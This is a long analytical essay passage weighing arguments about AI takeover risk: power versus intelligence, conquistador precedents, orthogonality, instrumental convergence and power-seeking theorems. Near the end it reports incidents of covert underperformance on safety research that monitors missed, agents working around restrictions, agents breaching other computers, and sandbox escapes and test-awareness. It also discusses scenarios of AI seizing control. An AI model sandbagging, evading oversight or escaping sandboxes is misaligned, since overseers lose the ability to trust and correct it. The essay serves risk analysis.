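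The defensive AIs would also have to be reliably on people's side. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems built from the same models or data can make the same errors at the same time, and that AIs may coordinate with each other. Ten defensive AIs with the same flaws would be much less than ten times as safe as one. The defences also need funding. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) favour making society more resilient over emergency restrictions on AI, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

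### What intelligence buys among people

Grace finds little sign that intelligence reliably brings power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be somewhat more intelligent than average, but not radically so, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major political force. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them.

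An obvious objection is that people are too similar for the comparison to be informative. Grace responds that human ability in chess varies widely, as Vinding also finds. But an IQ of 130 is only two standard deviations above average, and these earnings figures come from people who share the same laws and technology and can hire one another. They are weak evidence about an AI that outperforms every expert in every field. The relationship between adults and five-year-olds is a closer comparison, and adults control nearly everything in it, though they are also bigger and have legal authority over children.

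Grace also expects a smaller gap because the right comparison is between an independent AI and people using the best AI tools, which improve along with the AI. An AI painter would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She concedes that an independent AI could keep some advantages, such as choosing every step with the final goal in view. It would also avoid the delay of passing work between person and tool, which she thinks matters most for quick tasks. The delay would matter more in responding to an intrusion than in negotiating a treaty, where people have plenty of time to consult their tools.

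Grace's last objection is that the usual argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They too pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and do things no individual could do, yet hardly anyone expects them to exterminate humanity. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Grace accepts that this might work, but says the argument must then include this difference rather than rely on capability alone. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

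### The other factors of power

Sienicki and Sienicki summarise these dependencies in a formula for effective power:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η).

Here c stands for the system's relevant cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for the resources it can use, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for its coordination and connections with other systems, and η for the environment, including institutions and controls. They leave the function F unspecified and don't claim that increasing any one factor always increases power.

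Because power depends on so many factors, a large intelligence gap can matter little. An AI could be far better than any mathematician but run for only an hour at a time, keep no memory between sessions, and be able only to send proofs to a program that accepts or rejects them. Its c would be very high, but it would have no machines, staff or money. It might still influence the people who read its proofs.

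A system with little or no intelligence can have enormous effects. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update had no goals, but it had permission to run at the deepest level of all those machines. A modestly capable AI with the same permissions could do at least as much damage. Damage on that scale wouldn't make it a danger to civilisation, since people repaired the computers. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of serious disruption is not evidence that humanity could never recover.

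The main dispute is about whether intelligence can increase the other factors. If F is smooth, the effect of a small increase in capability is

dP/dc = ∂F/∂c + (∂F/∂r) × (dr/dc) + similar terms for autonomy, authority and coordination.

The term ∂F/∂c is the power that extra capability brings when everything else stays the same. It is close to zero for the mathematician in the box. The next term is the power gained by using extra capability to acquire resources, for instance by hacking into a data centre. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep these indirect terms small by limiting what a system can reach. Proponents of the gap argument expect them to be large because an intelligent agent looks for ways to acquire resources. Each side can be right about different systems. Limits that hold when a system is first deployed are also weak evidence that it will stay limited, since operators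 often give a useful system more access over time.

### Chess without a knight or a queen

Chess can test whether skill makes up for fewer resources, because a strong program can start with a piece missing. In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which began each game without one of its knights. Smerdon won by five points to one.

Smerdon's rating was around 2500, and Komodo's was around 3400 on lists where programs mostly play each other. With a 900-point gap, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player in an ordinary match will score 0.0056 points per game, or about a thirtieth of a point over six games. Smerdon scored five out of six, which is what one would expect of a player about 280 points (400 × log10(5)) stronger than the opponent. Komodo's missing knight therefore made up for a gap of some 900 points and added about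 280 more. Six games are too few for an exact figure, but a moderate difference in material clearly outweighed a very large difference in skill.

Later programs did much better. Developers trained versions of Leela Chess Zero specifically to play with a piece missing, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. One version starts without its queen, the strongest piece, and still beats many club players in fast games. A grandmaster with plenty of time should beat it comfortably by exchanging pieces until the extra queen decides the game. The newer versions win by avoiding exchanges and setting problems that a hurried person is likely to get wrong. So how much an advantage in resources helps depends on how much time its owner has to use it and how well the other side knows the owner's weaknesses.

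In one respect, chess overstates the advantage of having more resources, because Komodo couldn't earn a new knight between games, persuade Smerdon's pawns to change sides or start a second game without his knowledge. If an AI could do such things, its early disadvantage would shrink over time. On the other hand, Komodo was guaranteed a move every turn, while people who have noticed a dangerous AI don't have to let it keep acting.

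### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how quickly a party with few resources can acquire more, even when it is no more intelligent than its opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats both conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

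Daniel Kokotajlo argues that someone could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined or growing much faster than everyone else for a while. Cortés never had more power than everyone else in Mexico. Native peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, supplied nearly all of the army that took the capital. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. In both cases the local population could have destroyed the invaders if it had acted together. A takeover therefore doesn't require decisive power, defined as the ability to get one's way against everyone's combined resistance. An AI might succeed without it by playing states or companies off against each other.

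Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, attributes the victories mainly to better technology and strategy. Some readers objected that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause. He answered that disease didn't help Afonso, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. These writers had reason to exaggerate how easily the Spanish outwitted their opponents, so their accounts need some caution.

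The successful expeditions are also the ones people remember. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528 with weapons and ambitions similar to theirs, and only four are known to have survived. He found no empire whose ruler he could seize and no large army of discontented subjects to recruit, and without either, even considerable advantages in technology helped him little.

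*Precedents for the unprecedented* uses Pizarro to argue that if modest advantages in information and coordination could redirect a civilisation, a superintelligence with a much larger advantage in foresight could too. That is plausible, but the case doesn't support the claim about intelligence, because Pizarro also had steel, horses, ships and a kingdom that could send more men. An AI on someone else's computers has none of these at first, though people are already eager to connect it to what they own, which may give it an advantage he lacked.

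A large intelligence gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. Cortés and Pizarro managed without one, and an AI far more intelligent than people could still lack the means to act or face opponents who use their resources well. A gap makes takeover more likely to the extent that the AI has time, connections and divided opponents. Nobody can therefore estimate the factor for power in the gap argument's probability calculation from the size of the gap alone. That factor might be low for a superintelligence in a closed laboratory and high for the same system after ten years of running factories and armies.

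### Controlling agents that know more

People already control many agents that know more than they do. Few voters could set an interest rate or write a judgment on patent law, yet central banks and courts rarely seize power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines how such control works and whether it would extend to a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with treaties.

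A central bank publishes its minutes, so outsiders can see its reasoning. Its leaders must testify to legislators, who have their own economists, and politicians can replace them when their terms end. Rost stresses that these checks work separately. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee, and a committee that asks poor questions can still see that prices have doubled. Courts have a similar safeguard, because a sufficiently diligent citizen could follow even a 200-page opinion that hardly anyone reads.

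Rost argues that all these checks depend on whether overseers can judge the agent's performance for themselves. If the agent far exceeds them in every relevant respect, the checks fail together. Three independent checks that each miss one bad decision in ten would let only one in a thousand past all three. But if all three miss the same decisions, because nobody but the agent understands them, one in ten gets through, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help.

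The Roman dictatorship is Rost's example of a powerful agent that accepted correction. In an emergency the Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to limited superiority, shared social norms and the consequences of refusing to step down. Four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life. His advantage over the senators in intelligence was hardly greater than Cincinnatus's had been, but he had a loyal army. The Roman cases suggest that military command can matter more than superior intelligence.

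Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks must fail under a radical difference. How large a gap would have that effect remains an open question. With trustworthy AI tools of their own, overseers might cope with a much larger gap than legislators could today. Rost also considers only a single superintelligence, and accepts that several systems with different objectives might check one another.

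Existing experts are also limited to their own fields, while a superintelligence might not be. Central bankers know more than legislators about money, but not about persuasion, policing or war, and other people command the police and the army. Governments could divide authority among AIs in the same way, even if each one were more intelligent than any minister. People could also judge an AI by its results, which requires no insight into its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising basis for legitimate AI authority, but warns that a superintelligence could foresee how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. Legislators can learn from results when a bad interest rate can be corrected at the next meeting, but they couldn't correct a decision that gave away control of the army.

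## What follows when the AI's goals are unknown

If people could no longer correct a superintelligent AI, their future would depend on its goals. Nobody can say what those goals would be, and many people see this as a reason for fear. They reason that since nobody can rule out goals that leave people unprotected, there must be a serious risk that the AI will have such goals.

Not knowing an AI's goals doesn't by itself show that the risk of catastrophe is non-negligible. A train passenger can't rule out that the stranger in the next seat wants to kill them, but sits down anyway because experience shows that murderers are rare. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. Proponents of the argument try to make up for this lack of experience with two theses that Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could have dangerous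 goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to show that dangerous behaviour is likely.

### Orthogonality

The thesis that intelligence can go with almost any final goal is based on how a planner works. A planner lists possible actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and picks the action with the best score. It uses intelligence to list and predict. The goal is only the rule for scoring, and someone could replace that rule without changing the rest of the planner.

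In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) mention a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system normally gave a molecule a lower score if it was likely to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead, which left its skill at chemistry unchanged.

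The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom wrote "more or less any". Some goals are too complicated for a simple mind to hold, and an agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, but neither exception implies that an intelligent agent would be kind.

The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to be benevolent because it was so intelligent. But it gives no support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous, since one devoted to human welfare is just as possible.

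### Instrumental convergence

The second thesis is that some means are useful for nearly any final goal. Staying in operation is one of them because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, an AI that no longer exists can't achieve anything. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. An AI that wanted to cure diseases could use money and computing too. Neither AI would need to value them for their own sake, and someone who didn't know an AI's goal could still guess that it would want both.

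But a means can be useful without being worth the risk. Suppose an AI that wants only to prove one theorem has a 95 per cent chance of doing so with the computers it has, and would have a 99.9 per cent chance if it seized every computer on Earth. If q is the chance that the attempt fails and people switch the AI off, seizing the computers gives it a 0.999 × (1 − q) chance of a proof, which is better than 0.95 only if q is below about 4.9 per cent. With these invented figures, the AI might seize the computers if it were powerful enough to be almost sure of success, but not if it were likely to fail. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible might accept a much higher risk because it would have more to gain.

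Some goals, such as the goal of doing nothing, give an AI no reason to seek power. Bales and colleagues also report an objection from the legal scholar Peter Salib, who doubts that AIs would generally want to improve themselves. An AI might see self-improvement as dangerous because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, much as people might be unable to control the goals of the AI they build.

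The pseudonymous Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the idea may be too vague to have yielded any real predictions. This complaint is partly fair, because "a wide range of goals" could mean half of them or nearly all of them, and almost any behaviour by an AI can look like acquiring resources of some kind. Still, a vague claim can be useful. "Most people would accept free money" is also vague, but a prediction based on it would usually be right.

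### Pinker and Alexander on the drive for power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He traced people's desire for power to their evolution, which an engineered system doesn't share. His distinction between intelligence and motivation is close to the orthogonality thesis, though he finds it reassuring.

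Pinker later mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers quoted the phrase in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a forum discussion of a 2022 debate, and objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. They argued that an AI could seek power because power is useful, without any lust for it.

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in which he stood by his view that most scenarios of doom are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. He first objected that such scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks any intelligent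 system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his case did not depend on anything so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point surpass people. He pointed out that the AIs that are best at translating languages are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. Researchers have found a similar link between cognitive abilities in rats, primates and birds.

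This is a good answer to Pinker's argument about intelligence, but it doesn't address motivation. An AI could be the best in the world at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting without wanting anything for itself.

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), opens by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, eventually finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

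In that ending, Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its factories, much as Hawking's engineers flood the anthill, and not out of a lust for domination. But Pinker could ask why it wants so many factories. An AI with a limited goal, such as keeping a city's water clean, would have little use for factories in Antarctica. The scenario depends on developers giving an AI an open-ended goal, or on training producing one by accident. Whether that is likely depends on how developers build AI, so a theory of intelligence alone can't settle it.

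### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes their reconstruction of that case. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers every ability that matters, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

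On one view, general intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics and reflect on one's own goals. A machine with far more of it than people have would therefore see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal. A machine that could never question its goal might be dangerous in some ways, but on this view it would lack the general intelligence that was supposed to put it beyond human control.

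Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, he says, but it would rarely have a reason to revise them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

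Häggström allows for some exceptions. A more powerful AI might capture the paperclip maximiser and threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the maximiser agreed to care about ecosystems instead. In return, the more powerful AI would maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser would rewrite its goal, but only because doing so would secure the most paperclips.

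Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who believe in the danger expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop before it realised that killing people has negative utility. Häggström answers that it could consider that thought and reject it, since "negative utility" to this machine would just mean winning fewer games. He compares this to an intelligent person considering and rejecting the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

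Häggström's reply succeeds as a defence of orthogonality, since nothing in the story is contradictory. But it assumes a machine with one clear final goal that it uses to judge everything else. People aren't like that, as Häggström says. They often don't know what they want, and may not have final goals at all. AI models that learn from human writing might be more like people than like the paperclip maximiser. A machine with several loosely held goals could revise some of them in light of others, as Müller and Cannon expect, though not necessarily for the better. If it cared about both honesty and results, and the two conflicted, it might give up honesty.

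Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any such moral transformation. These people had as much general intelligence as anyone else.

The hope that intelligence improves morals also appears in less technical forms. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", such as the wrongness of killing all humans. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, could support this hope. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones.

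A superintelligence that discovered moral truths would also have to act on them. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. And the truths might not favour people. If morality required only the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, a superintelligence might replace people with creatures that enjoyed life more and used less energy. The human record is mixed too. Concern for animals has grown over the past two centuries, but people now kill more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year. The possibility that a superintelligence would discover morality and follow it therefore makes good goals somewhat more likely, but it is a weak reason to rely on its goals being good.

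### Counting possible goals

Counting possible goals is a simple way to try to move from showing that catastrophe is possible to estimating how probable it is. Hardly any of the final goals a mind could have include concern for people. If all possible goals are equally likely, an AI's goal will almost certainly give people no protection.

But "as likely to be any one as any other" has no single meaning. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nobody knows anything else about them. The chance that a cube has a side shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is, and 1/8 if every volume is. Someone who sorts goals into "protective" and "unprotective" can likewise get a probability of 1/2 for good goals. Adding a third category gives 1/3, and counting every arrangement of matter that a machine might want gives practically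 zero.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly disputed the claim that trained AIs would probably scheme, pretending to share their developers' goals to gain power later. Some people had argued for this claim by saying that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn.

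For example, suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now has to label 100 new photographs. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways to label them, all compatible with the right answers on the old photographs. Only 5,051 of these get at least 98 of the new photographs right. If every labelling were equally likely, the chance of doing this well would be about four in a billion billion billion. Good networks routinely do this well because training doesn't make every labelling equally likely.

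Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that we should instead count the possible settings of a network's weights, or count programs in a way that favors simple ones. Counting this way would explain why networks learn. The likelihood of scheming would then depend on how simple the various goals are. This is a better argument, but it doesn't yield a number either, because nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of a goal inside a large network.

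Belrose and Pope remove one reason to expect bad goals, and their comparison with photographs offers some reason for optimism. But networks do well on new photographs partly because these resemble the ones they were trained on. An AI that acquired decisive power would be in a situation quite unlike anything in its training.

### Mathematical models of power-seeking

Several researchers have studied mathematically whether agents with unknown goals would seek power. In a simple example, a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a switch that turns it off permanently, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in. This gives four possible outcomes. If every ranking of them is equally likely, there is a three in four chance that the robot's favourite is one of the rooms and it would therefore choose the hall. With a thousand rooms, the chance would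 be 1,000 in 1,001.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a large class of environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down. They showed that if the agent plans perfectly and the environment has certain symmetries, as the corridor does between its rooms, then for most possible goals the best plan keeps more options open.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges as evidence that AI would disempower humanity. The corridor example illustrates the gap between the theorems and that conclusion, because a robot that avoids the switch to keep a thousand rooms available has more options but hasn't taken anything from anyone.

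J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claims. Gallow assumes a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Such an agent tends to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow didn't find that such an agent generally tends to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the results at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

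Some of these tendencies can be slight. Suppose an agent has three options. Two have certain outcomes, the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes, and the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. Because the coin toss averages two values, it is less likely to be extremely good, and so less likely to be the best option. It is still the best about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. In this case, knowing only that the agent prefers certainty would hardly help predict its choice.

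Christian Tarsney reached a more cautious version of Bostrom's conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). Tarsney uses an abstract decision-theoretic framework to ask when one option gives an agent more power than another. Sometimes the answer is clear without knowing the agent's goals. Someone with the keys to ten buildings has more power than someone with the keys to only nine of those buildings. But whether a large fortune or command of a small army gives more power depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent with absolute power has more power than any other by any standard.

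The gap argument is about that exception, so the models give some support to the fear of a superintelligence, but much less to similar fears about AIs with limited options. They don't provide a probability that a superintelligence's goals will be bad. Bales and colleagues also point out that Gallow's negative results, like the theorems, depend on random desires. If training gives AIs goals that are far from random, both the alarming and the reassuring results may barely apply to them.

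### How training shapes goals

Developers choose the data and tasks they use to train an AI, so its goals aren't a random sample of all possible goals. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts it slightly to make higher scores more likely, without anyone writing a goal into it directly.

Bales and colleagues give two examples of how this can go wrong. In the first, developers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points, so it learned to steer in circles, collecting points without finishing. In the second, a system learned to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and picked up shields because they gave protection. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. The reward in this case was fine, but the system had learned a habit that was useful only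 where it had trained.

Both systems ended up with goals close to the ones their developers intended. The boat learned to score points in a boating game, not to pursue an unrelated goal such as making paperclips. Training thus greatly narrows the range of likely goals, but it still allows mistakes that would be harmless in a game and serious in an AI with decisive power.

Researchers disagree about how serious the risk is. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) replies to a similar argument from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks AIs with alien motivations could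 still be safe, as long as they follow instructions on the inputs that matter. Similarly, a bus company doesn't need to know what its drivers want from life if they stop at every red light on their routes. But the most important input for an AI is a real chance to take power, and developers can't safely give it one for practice.

Some researchers reject the assumption that advanced AI must have goals. Bales and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that developers can and should build very capable systems without them. Carlsmith has argued that goals are so useful for complex tasks that developers will probably want to include them, or training will produce them anyway. The spread of AI agents since then suggests that developers do want systems that pursue objectives over many steps.

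### What present models do

OpenAI reported an unintended tendency of this sort in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its model GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

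The model's poor work was associated with ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The model instead deceived the people who were supposed to oversee it, apparently out of moral concern. This complicates the hope that better morals will make AI safe.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. METR had found something similar but more serious when it investigated July's attack on Hugging Face. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, and their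 main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These agents sought access to other people's computers as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Arepo criticises attempts to explain the attack this way, and a simpler explanation would be enough. Developers had rewarded these systems for completing tasks, and they persisted too far. None of the cases is evidence that the agents planned to take control of anything larger.

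Encouragingly, developers can evidently reduce bad behaviour a great deal within one model generation. In tests reported by Help Net Security in November 2026, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep them isolated. Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, but its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in only 3.1 per cent.

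However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model with good goals and a model that only behaves well under observation would both do well when they suspect a test, so good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

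### Putting probabilities on the goals

Suppose an AI has decisive power, but we don't know whether its goals are protective of human interests, indifferent to them or opposed to them. An AI also counts as indifferent here if it has some goodwill towards people but would set it aside whenever they were in the way. The total risk of catastrophe is the average of the risks under each kind of goal, weighted by how likely that kind is. The table shows this calculation, with illustrative figures, for two people who agree about the risk under each kind of goal but disagree about how likely each kind is.

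| Goals | Risk of catastrophe | First person's credence | Adds to risk | Second person's credence | Adds to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 97% | 0.10% |
| Indifferent | 20% | 25% | 5.00% | 2.9% | 0.58% |
| Opposed | 60% | 5% | 3.00% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Total | | 100% | 8.07% | 100% | 0.74% |

The first person gets a risk of about 8 per cent, even though they think protective goals are by far the most likely. The second gets about 0.7 per cent, about an eleventh of that. Bensinger and colleagues would reject both columns as far too optimistic. These totals apply only if the AI already has decisive power. If the chance of a large gap is 0.8 and the chance that it brings decisive power is 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, the totals fall to about 3.2 and 0.3 per cent.

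Tests could in principle persuade the first person of the second's view, but only if AIs with other goals rarely passed them. Suppose an AI with protective goals passes a set of tests 99 per cent of the time, and an AI with other goals passes 90 per cent of the time because it detects when people are testing it. After a pass, the first person should raise their credence in protective goals only from 70 to 72 per cent. If AIs with other goals passed just 10 per cent of the time, a pass should raise it to 96 per cent. For a pass to raise it to 97 per cent, those AIs would have to pass only about 7 per cent of the time.

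The result also depends heavily on the 20 per cent risk from an indifferent AI, which accounts for most of the total in both columns. If that risk were 2 per cent and the first person's beliefs about the AI's goals stayed the same, their total would fall from about 8 to 3.6 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would rise to about 26 per cent.

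## Whether a far more powerful AI would have reason to spare people

An AI that had decisive power and cared nothing for people might still leave them alone because they were useful to it or because getting rid of them wasn't worth the trouble. A common objection to the idea that such an AI would trade with people is that people don't trade with ants.

### What ants could sell

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, takes this reply literally and asks why people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that people are so much stronger and cleverer than ants that they can take whatever the ants have. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to a crack, or check for smoke inside a wall. People would pay for this work but can't get it by force, which would at best let them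 kill the ants and take their dirt and small bits of food.

Ant labor would also be cheap. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if it is sugar. Grace adds something to tempt the ants away from foraging and guesses a wage of $5 a day for the whole colony. She estimates their output from a species that strips the meat from carcasses. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. At the $35 an hour she cites for light cleaning in America, $5 buys less than nine minutes of a person's time.

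In Grace's view, people can't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or what they would give in return, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Very little communication would be enough. If people could offer a colony a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. AI can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. People would understand an offer to leave them alive if they moved out of the way, even if most of a superintelligence's concepts were beyond them.

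Grace concedes that the comparison may be less favourable to people in another respect, since ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. People also own much more that is worth taking, such as farmland, power stations and chip factories, whereas an ant colony's labour is worth more than its possessions. Grace's essay refutes the idea that the strong never gain by trading with the weak, but it gives less reason to think that an AI would rather hire people than rob them.

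### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Economists argue that a party can remain useful even if it is worse than others at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which a party has in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast as Betty but still saves $200 by hiring her.

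Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its servers better than people could, but steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. It might therefore hire people to do the repairs in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would lose to each interruption. On this account, a wider intelligence gap could even make trade with people more valuable.

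Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that trade can benefit both sides but not that this would give a far more powerful AI reason to spare people. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he gives an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. He then points out that the arithmetic takes everybody's labour as given, although real workers need food to stay alive.

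Suppose a person needs resources worth 100 a day to stay alive, and an AI can get the same work done by machine for 1. The AI will pay at most 1 for the person's work. If the person has no other income, a wage of 0.5 leaves both sides better off than no trade, but the person is still 99.5 short and starves. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory of comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but doesn't guarantee anyone a wage they can live on. Horses are the usual example, since their numbers collapsed once machines could do their work for less than the price of their hay.

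*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to become obsolete as horses did, because they can specialise, find new ways to work alongside machines, and share in the wealth from automation through ownership. Ownership is the strongest of these reasons, since someone who receives 99 a day in rent or dividends can live on a wage of 1. But property rights depend on courts or police that can enforce them, and an AI with decisive power could ignore both.

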